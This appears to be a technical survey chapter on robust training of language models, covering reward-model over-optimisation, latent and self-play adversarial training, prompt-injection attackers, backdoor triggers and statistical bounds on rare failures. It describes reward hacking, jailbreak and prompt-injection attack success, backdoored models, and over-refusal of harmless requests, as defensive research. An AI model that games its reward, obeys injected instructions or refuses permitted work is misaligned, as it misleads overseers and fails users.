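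Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the error budget is 0.5. The best threshold is 0.65. The first response gets a probability of $(1.0-0.65)/0.5=0.7$, the second gets $(0.8-0.65)/0.5=0.3$, and the third gets 0.

| Policy | Probabilities | Estimated value | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top response | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
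| DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| DRRO | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Each policy is best by its own standard, but DRO's hedge has higher worst-case regret than not hedging. Its regret is highest when the first response is worth 1.5, because it gives that response only half the time. DRRO balances this case against the one where the second response is worth 1.3, and its regret is 0.21 in both.

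Changing the budget shows another difference.

| Error budget | DRRO | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

DRO gives equal probability to every response it uses, regardless of the estimated differences between them. DRRO adds lower-ranked responses gradually and still gives higher-ranked ones more probability. Both approach a uniform distribution over responses as the budget grows.

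### When the ranking is right

Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's true expected reward is at least as high as DRO's if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, no matter how inaccurate its scores are. If the true rewards in the example are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, DRRO earns 0.81 and DRO earns 0.75.

The proof shows that, for every k, DRRO puts at least as much total probability as DRO on the best k responses. Reward models learn from comparisons, so a correct ranking with badly scaled scores is a natural case to consider. If the ranking is right, the best policy is to give the top response every time, which earns 0.9 here. Protection against reward model error is unnecessary in that case, and the theorem shows that DRRO gives up no more reward than DRO does.

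When the reward model ranks the responses wrongly, the order of the three policies can reverse. If the true rewards are 0.7, 1.0 and 0.2, which is within the budget, DRO earns 0.85, DRRO 0.79 and always giving the top response 0.7. DRRO's regret is then 0.21, the most its guarantee allows, while DRO's is 0.15.

Neither guarantee holds if the true reward is outside the set. Suppose the first response has a true reward of 0 and the other two estimates are correct, so the total error is 1.0. DRRO then earns 0.24, for a regret of 0.56, and DRO earns 0.40, which is below the minimum of 0.65 it guarantees within the set.

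### Regret bounds and data coverage

Wang and colleagues also bound each method's regret in terms of how well the reward model's training data cover the responses. Here they measure error as an average weighted by coverage, and they consider only policies within a certain distance of the original model. Let $\mu(y)$ be the share of the data on response $y$, $\varepsilon$ the largest average error allowed, and $\pi^*$ the best policy under the true reward. For a single prompt, the bounds are

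$$\text{DRO: }2\varepsilon\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)},\qquad \text{DRRO: }2\varepsilon\max_{\beta}\max_y\frac{|\beta(y)-\pi^*(y)|}{\mu(y)},$$

where $\beta$ ranges over the policies that are optimal for some reward function in the set. Both bounds require the true reward to be in the set.

DRRO's bound depends only on how much the candidate policies differ. Suppose three responses make up 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the data, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the best policy chooses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the only other candidate uses (0.8, 0.2, 0), the bound is 0.36 for DRO and 0.05 for DRRO. DRRO's bound is smaller because the two policies mostly agree, so errors that affect both equally cancel out.

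The advantage disappears when the candidates are very different. If one always gives the first response, the other always gives the second, and the first is best, the bounds are 0.40 for DRO and 0.50 for DRRO. These bounds are only upper limits, so a smaller bound for one method does not prove that its policy is better.

### From the theorem to the training code

Wang and colleagues build their algorithm on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To turn this into DRRO, they add a bonus to the rewards before comparing them. In the exact version, the whole bonus $\delta$ goes to the response with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. If the policy in the example starts out always giving the first response, the three values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the second response gets the bonus.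 Its probability then rises until the first two values are equal at 0.65.

Nobody can find that maximum over every possible text, so the algorithm makes a series of approximations. The first is to replace the maximum with a soft maximum,

$$\tau\log\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\Big(\frac{\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i}{\tau}\Big),$$

which divides the bonus among responses in proportion to the terms of the sum. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly it does so. The soft maximum exceeds the true one by at most $\tau\log n$.

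The paper gives this bound only as a formula. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $150{,}000^{500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens, a number whose logarithm is about 5,960. At $\tau=2$, the value in the main experiment, the bound is about 11,900. For the experiment's own limit of 128 tokens, it is about 3,050. Rewards differ by only around 1 between the trained policies, so a bound this large gives no useful guarantee of how close the algorithm comes to the exact solution.

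The actual gap is also large. If all scores lie within a range of 10 points and the budget is modest, the soft maximum exceeds the true one by nearly the full 3,050, because it adds up so many similar terms. Most of that excess is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. But the bonus is also divided among so many responses that none receives a noticeable share, and the hedge practically disappears. A much lower temperature would prevent this, but bringing the bound down to 0.1 would require a $\tau$ of about 0.00007, and a difference of 0.01 in reward would then change a response's weight by a factor of about $10^{66}$.

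The second approximation is to estimate the bonus from a few samples, 16 per prompt in the experiment. The algorithm weights each sample to correct for how likely the policy was to produce it. The paper's error bound for this step applies at 95% confidence only if the largest possible weight is at most about 1.35 times the average. Whole responses can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so the weights probably vary more than that.

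The third approximation replaces each response's tiny probability with its share of the group's total probability. To compensate, Wang and colleagues multiply the budget by $G/n$, where $G$ is the group size and $n$ is the number of possible responses. This assumes that a sampled response has a probability of roughly $1/n$, which is about $10^{-663}$ for responses of 128 tokens. But if a model gives each token it chooses a probability of one third, a response of that length has a far larger probability, about $10^{-61}$. Undoing the scaling turns the experiment's fixed budget of 40, for a group of 16, into a budget of $2.5n$ in the theorem. The theorem's uncertainty set would then include reward functions in which a single response is worth more than $10^{660}$ points.

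The normalised formula can also shrink the bonus to almost nothing. Suppose a group has two responses with equal rewards, a scaled budget of 5 and $\tau=2$. If the responses have equal shares of the probability, each gets a bonus of 2.5. If the shares are 0.999 and 0.001, the bonuses are about 0.0008 and 0.01. Solving the soft objective exactly for these unequal shares would give bonuses of 0.4 and 4.6, with nearly all of the total going to the less likely response.

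The last choice is the budget, which in the preferred version grows in proportion to how far the policy has moved from the original model. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality that bounds the reward model's average error on the policy's own responses by a multiple of that distance plus an unknown term. But the uncertainty set limits the total error over all responses, which the inequality does not bound. They set the size of the budget by trying several values and checking the results with a second reward model. This tuning may work well, but it does not show that the true reward is in the set.

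The code is therefore a heuristic inspired by the theorem, and the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to the trained model. Similarly, in environment design, the theorem did not apply to the practical algorithm because the algorithm used estimates of regret.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset of conversations. A small reward model supplied the training reward. A larger one scored responses to 512 held-out prompts and was never used to update the policy. The two reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 85.7% of the time. The next table gives each method's highest held-out score, measured as improvement over the original model and averaged over five random seeds. PPO is an older training algorithm that also learns a value network.

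| Method | Peak held-out score | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one sampled response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Five reward models, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRO did worse than making no allowance for error, which fits the argument that pessimism about value can be too cautious. The best version of DRRO beat GRPO by 0.16, but the version closest to the exact formula did worse than GRPO. The gain therefore depends on the soft bonus and growing budget, which are the parts of the algorithm least connected to the theorem.

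Results also depended on the quality of the reward model. The methods scored similarly when the reward model agreed with the held-out model 95.2% of the time. When agreement was only 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more.

These scores are averages over prompts under a single held-out reward model. They do not measure worst-case regret, because nobody searched the uncertainty set for the reward function on which the trained policy does worst. The held-out model was also not fully independent. It had labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the training reward model, and it guided the choice of settings for DRRO. It was also used to find the peak of each run, and a developer without such a model would not know when to stop training.

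### Ensembles and random criteria

The two ensembles in the table represent uncertainty about the reward more simply. A developer trains several reward models and either averages their scores, subtracts a penalty when they disagree, or takes the lowest score for each response. Taking the lowest score resembles maximin over a small set of reward models, but is more pessimistic.

Suppose one reward model gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, a second does the reverse, and both give response C a score of 0.3. The lowest scores for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.3, so a policy trained on them always gives C. But choosing between A and B with equal probability would earn 0.5 on average under either model. The lowest score is taken separately for each response, so it can come from a different model each time, just as the worst-case wind in a rectangular set of dynamics can differ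 on each leg of a flight.

An ensemble also does not protect against an error that all its members share. If every reward model overrates apologies, even the lowest of their scores will be too high. However, the poor results in this experiment are weak evidence against ensembles in general, because the five members were small models built on different base networks from the single reward model that the other methods used.

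As a remedy, Yang and colleagues drop a random 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. This is closer to domain randomisation than to worst-case training, because the policy still maximises an average over random subsets of the criteria. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 50.4% with ordinary training and as much as 57.4% with random criteria. The method slowed over-optimisation but didn't stop it, as the score still fell 18.0 or 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with ordinary training.

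### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the uncertainty set by correlation instead of total error. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Outside that behaviour, the reward function and the proxy may differ without limit.

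Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let $c$ be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let $\chi^2$ measure how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. The worst-case value is then

$$\rho\,c-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-c^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the proxy's improvement that must carry over to the true reward. The second penalises changes in behaviour that the proxy reward does not explain, because the adversary can make those changes harmful.

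Suppose the reference policy chooses each of four responses with equal probability, their rescaled proxy rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and $\rho$ is 0.4. A policy that splits its choices equally between the two responses with proxy reward 1 has $c=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, so its worst-case value is 0.4. A policy that always gives the first response also has $c=1$, but its $\chi^2$ is 3 and its worst-case value is about −0.90. Its proxy reward is no higher than the first policy's, and it relies entirely on one response whose true reward might be low.

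A developer who maximises this expression gets a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy. The theorem requires the true reward to be in the set and the policy to avoid anything the reference policy would never do. The expression heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, even when the theorem allows it. For example, a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, and the new policy once in a hundred, adds about 100 to $\chi^2$. The correlation $\rho$ is usually unknown, and Liu and colleagues choose it by grid search.

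In the language-model experiment, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The next table compares the paper's method with an ensemble and with ORPO, an earlier method that penalises $\chi^2$ without subtracting $c^2$.

| Policy | Stand-in for true reward | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 15.97 | 0 |
| Ensemble | 16.12 | below −0.10 |
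| ORPO | 16.51 | −1.84 |
| Maximin | 16.32 | −0.10 |

Maximin training achieved a slightly smaller gain than ORPO but a much better worst case. The reference policy's worst-case value is 0 by definition, since it involves no change in behaviour, so an exact maximin policy can never score below 0. The trained policy did score below 0, which means its bound allows the true reward to be slightly lower than before training. The improvement from 15.97 to 16.32 is real on this one measure, but the bound did not guarantee it.

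### Narrowing the set by asking questions

A developer can also reduce the uncertainty instead of planning around it. Dann and colleagues train a simulator against the policy that best exploits its errors, and they suggest that the same approach would apply to reward models. This would require reliable judgements of the exploiting policy's responses.

Preference elicitation asks people questions chosen to reveal how they value different outcomes. It fits well with minimax regret because each answer rules out part of the uncertainty set and can lower the smallest worst-case regret that any policy achieves. Suppose someone gives two objectives weights $w$ and $1-w$, and we know only that $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Policy A scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, policy B does the reverse, and policy C scores 0.6 on both. C has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.2. If the person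 then says that the first objective matters at least as much as the second, $w$ must be at least 0.5, and A now has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.1. If they also prefer A to C, $w$ must be at least 0.6, and A has no regret.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, 2026) used questions of this kind to find out what people want from the system that allocates donated hearts. Each participant answered about 40 questions comparing overall outcomes, which combined objectives such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and fairness. The first stage of the method keeps every weight vector that fits the answers so far. The closer together the remaining vectors are, the more accurate the estimate is guaranteed to be. For outcomes scaled to length 1, if no two remaining vectors are more than 0.05 apart, the estimated value of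 any outcome is off by at most 0.05, and a policy that is optimal for the estimate has a regret of at most 0.1.

The researchers combined the participants' weights and optimised an allocation policy for the combined weights. Measured by those weights, the policy achieved 95% of what was possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

The certificate assumes that people answer consistently, within some margin of error, and that value is a weighted sum of known objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such structure, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, even for two people. People rarely agree on a short list of objectives for language-model responses, so it is hard to see how a few dozen questions could produce a comparable certificate.

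### Regret as a model of human judgement

Some methods use regret for a different purpose. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that when people compare two partly finished pieces of reasoning, they consider where each is likely to lead. Suppose neither of two partial solutions has earned any reward yet, but one has about a 90% chance of success and the other about 40%. A model based on reward so far cannot explain why people prefer the first. If a perfect solver would always succeed, the regrets are about 0.1 and 0.6, and a model based on regret predicts that people will choose the first about 62% of the time.

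Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization, puts this into a loss similar to DPO's. It builds on earlier work by Cho and colleagues, who also scored behaviour by regret and accounted for which policy produced it. A related method, contrastive preference learning, scores behaviour by how much worse each action is than the best available one.

Kim and colleagues report gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference data. But they use regret to interpret the annotators' choices. Their method minimises an average loss over the comparisons in the dataset, with no uncertainty set or adversary. A low loss means the model predicts those comparisons well, but it does not limit the policy's regret for any particular prompt, or under any reward function other than the one the comparisons imply.

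## Language models trained against adversarial prompts

Even a correct reward model does not determine how a language model will respond to prompts unlike those it trained on. Here each prompt is a level. If $h_\pi(x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ responds unacceptably to prompt $x$, developers want the maximum of $h_\pi(x)$ over the set of prompts $\mathcal{X}$ to be zero, or at least very small. A model that refuses every request achieves this, so developers also require useful answers to ordinary requests.

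Nobody can compute that maximum. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{103}$ prompts of 20 tokens. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) adds that an attacker cannot apply gradient methods directly to text, because tokens are discrete. Developers therefore have people or other models write prompts and test the model on those. A search that finds no failures does not prove the model safe, just as a Go program's wins against known opponents put no upper limit on its exploitability. Responses are also random, so a prompt that makes the model fail one time in a thousand will usually seem safe if it is tried only once.

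### A story filter that people tried to fool

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, made an early attempt at this ideal with a deliberately simple task. Their system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, in which no character was supposed to be injured. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected those it classified as injurious. The system failed when the classifier accepted an injurious sentence.

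Contractors wrote attacks by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then edited text with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. These three methods produced 18,910 of the final classifier's 166,210 training examples.

Training on adversarial examples roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The contractors still found failures, and the researchers found failures that were more blatant. Examples that fooled the final classifier were nearly as effective against earlier classifiers, so most of its weaknesses were probably old ones that training had not covered.

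Of 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 were injurious. Every classifier missed two or three of these, including the one with no adversarial training. The low failure rate came mostly from a very strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, which discarded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences without noticeably lowering story quality. Ziegler and colleagues caution that such a strict threshold may not work for open-ended tasks.

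### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text by changing the numbers inside the network, called activations, that represent the prompt. Activations vary continuously, so gradients can show which change makes a harmful answer more likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the adversary a specific harmful answer $\tilde y$ to aim for. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network that turns prompt $x$ into activations and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into a response. The adversary looks for a change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ that solves

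$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training loss. The developer then trains the network to give a harmless response $y$ despite that change. In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary changed activations at four layers, and only at the positions that held the prompt.

Training a model against changes to its activations can cover prompts that nobody has written. If the model responds safely to a prompt $x$ under every change of size up to $\varepsilon$, it also responds safely to any unknown prompt $x'$ whose activations are within $\varepsilon$ of those for $x$. Suppose a single number summarises the activations, a harmful request is at 0, and the model complies when the number exceeds 3. An undiscovered trigger phrase pushes it to 4. Training against all changes of up to 5 protects against the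 trigger without anyone having to find it. But if a harmless history question is at 4.5, the model will learn to refuse that too. The training also doesn't cover a different trick that pushes the number to 6.

The coverage is also limited to prompts of the same length. Each token has its own activations, so the changes allowed around a 20-token request correspond only to other 20-token prompts. If an attacker wraps the same request in 500 words, any protection has to come from generalisation.

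The advantage is clearest for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase. A search over text is unlikely to find that phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored models using rough guesses at the triggers. Average safety scores in the presence of the real triggers ranged from −12.7 to 0.6 after ordinary preference training, and from 0.7 to 3.8 when training included the latent adversary. The method also worked without any guesses.

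The next table gives the success rates of six kinds of attack on Llama3-8B, along with scores on a general knowledge test. The last row combines changes to activations with changes to the network's first layer, so it does not isolate the effect of the deeper changes.

| Training | Average of six attacks | Most successful attack | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
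| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with latent adversary | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

On an older model, the method matched or beat training against adversarial text on nearly every measure, using less than 1/700 as many passes through the network. The attack success rates in the table may be too high because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

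This training does not guarantee the model's behaviour, even under the allowed changes. Gradient search finds a change that is worse than similar ones, but an even worse one may exist elsewhere. Searching by hand, the researchers still found prompts that broke the trained Llama3 model. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the adversarial samples in this kind of training cover too narrow a range of behaviour.

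Latent adversarial training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. The trained Llama3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests in the researchers' own test. But Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied the method to two other models and tested them on harmless requests that look dangerous. Compliance fell from 92.4% to 0.4% on one model and from 94.8% to 55.2% on the other. Results depend heavily on the size of the allowed change and the choice of layers, and a poor choice can produce a model that is safe mainly because it over-refuses.

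### Self-play and its equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues' own method, Self-RedTeam, searches over real text. One language model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a given harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model labels the result. The attacker wins by getting a harmful response or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

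The theorem concerns a simplified game between an attacker and a defender. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal and between 0 and 1 for any other safe response. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. According to the theorem, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least that well, so the defender must be earning −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that it was at equilibrium.

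The argument works if the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. If the responses are random, it shows only that the defender's average reward is at least 0 on each prompt. A defender that responds harmfully half the time and perfectly the other half also averages 0, and the theorem permits this behaviour on a prompt that the attacker never sends at equilibrium.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap with a stronger kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusal always earns at least 0, so any response the defender might give at this equilibrium must also earn at least 0 and is therefore safe.

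That result is stronger, but it follows mostly from the assumption that the defender is already optimal on every prompt, which is what training is supposed to achieve. The proof never uses the attacker's strategy. A standard language model also gives every possible response some positive probability, so it cannot meet that assumption exactly unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable, and they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

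The simpler theorem has an approximate version that is easier to relate to training. Suppose the defender could raise its average reward by at most $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy, and the attacker could lower that reward by at most $\delta$ by changing its own. The defender's average reward is then at least $-(\varepsilon+\delta)$ on every prompt. If its safe responses to a prompt earn zero reward, as refusals do, at most a fraction $\varepsilon+\delta$ of its responses to that prompt are unsafe. The bound for the mouse in the cheese mazes had the same form. Here too, $\delta$ depends on the best possible attack, which nobody knows.

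### How far training gets

During training, Self-RedTeam's defender responded harmlessly to its own attacker almost 100% of the time. The next table shows how often other attacks succeeded against three sizes of Qwen2.5, before and after training.

| Model | Disguised harmful prompts | Repeatedly refined prompts | Multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% |
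| 7 billion parameters | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% |

Self-play clearly helped. The 14-billion-parameter model failed on 37.2% of the disguised prompts, compared with 50.5% when it was trained on a fixed set of attacks. But the remaining failures are far too common for the theorem's conclusion to hold even approximately. The first two columns involve single prompts, which the attacker could in principle have written, so $\delta$ was large there. The conversations are outside the game because Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message. The conversation test covered 50 harmful requests, so the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement from 88% to 80% is a difference of four requests.

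A larger training program can cover more attacks, but not all of them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. It trained against a variety of defenders, each of which had to resist the attack and finish its original task. It found more successful attacks than human testers did, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. During its own training, it could alter only one tool result or a limited set of unprivileged files, so the training did not cover attackers who control several sources at once. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

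Training can also stop short of equilibrium because the attacker becomes repetitive. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich, 2026) found that a common training algorithm tends to reduce the attacker's variety even when both sides learn. *DACE* (2026) describes a second problem, in which the defender loses its resistance to earlier attacks, and tries to counter both problems by rewarding varied attacks and replaying old ones.

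Each additional round of training seems to bring a smaller gain. In *CHASE* (2026), the average harm score on five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 after one round to 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. The attacker got past the defender more often in each round, but the responses it obtained became much less harmful.

Some methods deliberately use a different game from the one in the theorem. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the attacker and defender separate models and rewards that need not be opposites. This may improve training, but the proof above no longer applies, because the prompt that earns the attacker the most reward may not be the one that hurts the defender most.

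### When the judge is wrong

"Safe" in both theorems means that the judge gives the response a non-negative score. If the judge fails to detect some kind of harm, a defender that causes it can be at equilibrium. Training may even favour such responses if the judge rates them as helpful, as with other errors in a reward model.

In Self-RedTeam, the defender loses points for a harmful response and gains points for answering a request that the judge considers harmless. If the two amounts are equal, a harmful answer to such a request scores 0 and would count as safe under the theorem. Training still discourages that answer when the attacker sends the request, because a safe answer scores higher.

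Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains came from exploiting the judge. They trained a model with one judge and evaluated it with another, and 10 of 11 measures of safety and compliance still improved relative to the original model. The attacks in the last two columns of the table also used judges that were not used in training. These results make it unlikely that the improvement is an artefact of one judge, though there could still be kinds of harm that all the judges miss.

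### Generating prompts by estimated regret

Self-play for safety searches for the prompts that give the model the lowest reward. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest regret instead, so that training does not fill up with prompts that have no good answer. In its method, eva, a creator writes prompts and a solver answers them. Eva resembles ACCEL, which edited mazes that had high estimated regret.

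The creator samples several responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to each prompt and has a reward model score them. In the version for training on stored responses, estimated regret is the gap between the best and the worst:

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}(x)=\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i).$$

The other version subtracts the average score from the best score. The creator picks prompts with probability proportional to this estimate, rewrites them into new prompts, and trains the solver on the results.

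With DPO training, the method raised Gemma-2-9B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, from 51.6% to 60.1%. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts gave 57.5%, so much of the gain came from rewriting itself. Choosing prompts by estimated regret added the other 2.6 points, while favouring prompts with low estimated regret gave only 52.3%. The estimate is therefore a useful guide to which prompts to rewrite, but these scores measure average helpfulness, not worst-case regret or safety.

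If used to find safety failures, the estimate would miss prompts that always produce unsafe responses and give little weight to those that rarely do. Suppose a safe response scores 1, an unsafe one scores 0, and the creator samples four responses per prompt. The estimate averages 0.875 for a prompt that produces unsafe responses half the time, but only about 0.04 for one that produces them 1% of the time. For a prompt that always produces them, the estimate is 0, although the true regret is the largest possible. Estimates based on an agent's own past successes had the same flaw in navigation tasks.

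Ye and colleagues also state that the solver follows a minimax regret policy at equilibrium, at least locally, but they do not show that training reaches an equilibrium. They treat the reward model as correct throughout. They acknowledge that the creator may generate prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least reliable.

### What failure-free tests can bound

In adaptive evaluations of published defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found all 12 it studied vulnerable, and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Testing can still support a limited guarantee about a model's average failure rate instead of its response to the worst prompt.

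Suppose a developer draws $n$ prompts independently from a fixed distribution, samples one response to each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and a million give a limit of three in a million. At a billion queries a day, a rate of three in a million would still mean 3,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

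The story experiment's random tests were also too small to show whether adversarial training made ordinary failures somewhat rarer, because small numbers of failures are hard to tell apart. Two misses among 2,447 injurious examples give a 95% upper limit of about 0.26% on the failure rate, and three give about 0.32%.

The limit applies only to the average failure rate on the distribution that supplied the prompts. A prompt that makes up one in ten million queries would probably not appear in a million trials, even if the model failed on it every time. An attacker who knows that prompt can send it repeatedly. The limit also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

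In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a filter that checked the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent draws from one distribution, this would put the failure rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence. They were not, because the attacker adapted to earlier results. The result is good evidence about that attacker, but it doesn't give a 95% limit on the failure rate against a different one.

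### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A developer can learn more from each prompt by estimating its probability of producing a failure, even if every response seen so far was acceptable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this probability the elicitation probability. Even a small one matters over many queries. If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

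Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm often follows a power law,

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

which lets them fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extrapolate. Suppose the level that one query in 100 exceeds is one in a million, and the level that one in 1,000 exceeds is one in ten thousand. The logarithm shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in $n$, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

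The tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

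In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled responses and checked them for useful instructions. There, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts extend to at most a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, and they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model. A power law fitted to ten queries can also miss a rare type of prompt that behaves differently from all ten.

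Other methods reduce the compute needed to measure a small failure probability directly. Importance sampling draws harmful responses more often than the model would, then corrects the estimate for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 such samples matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most queries. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but devote more of their sampling to partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure.

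Estimates of how often a model produces a given output can be badly wrong for the rarest outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest of these, methods that search for triggering prompts often find none and estimate the probability as exactly zero.
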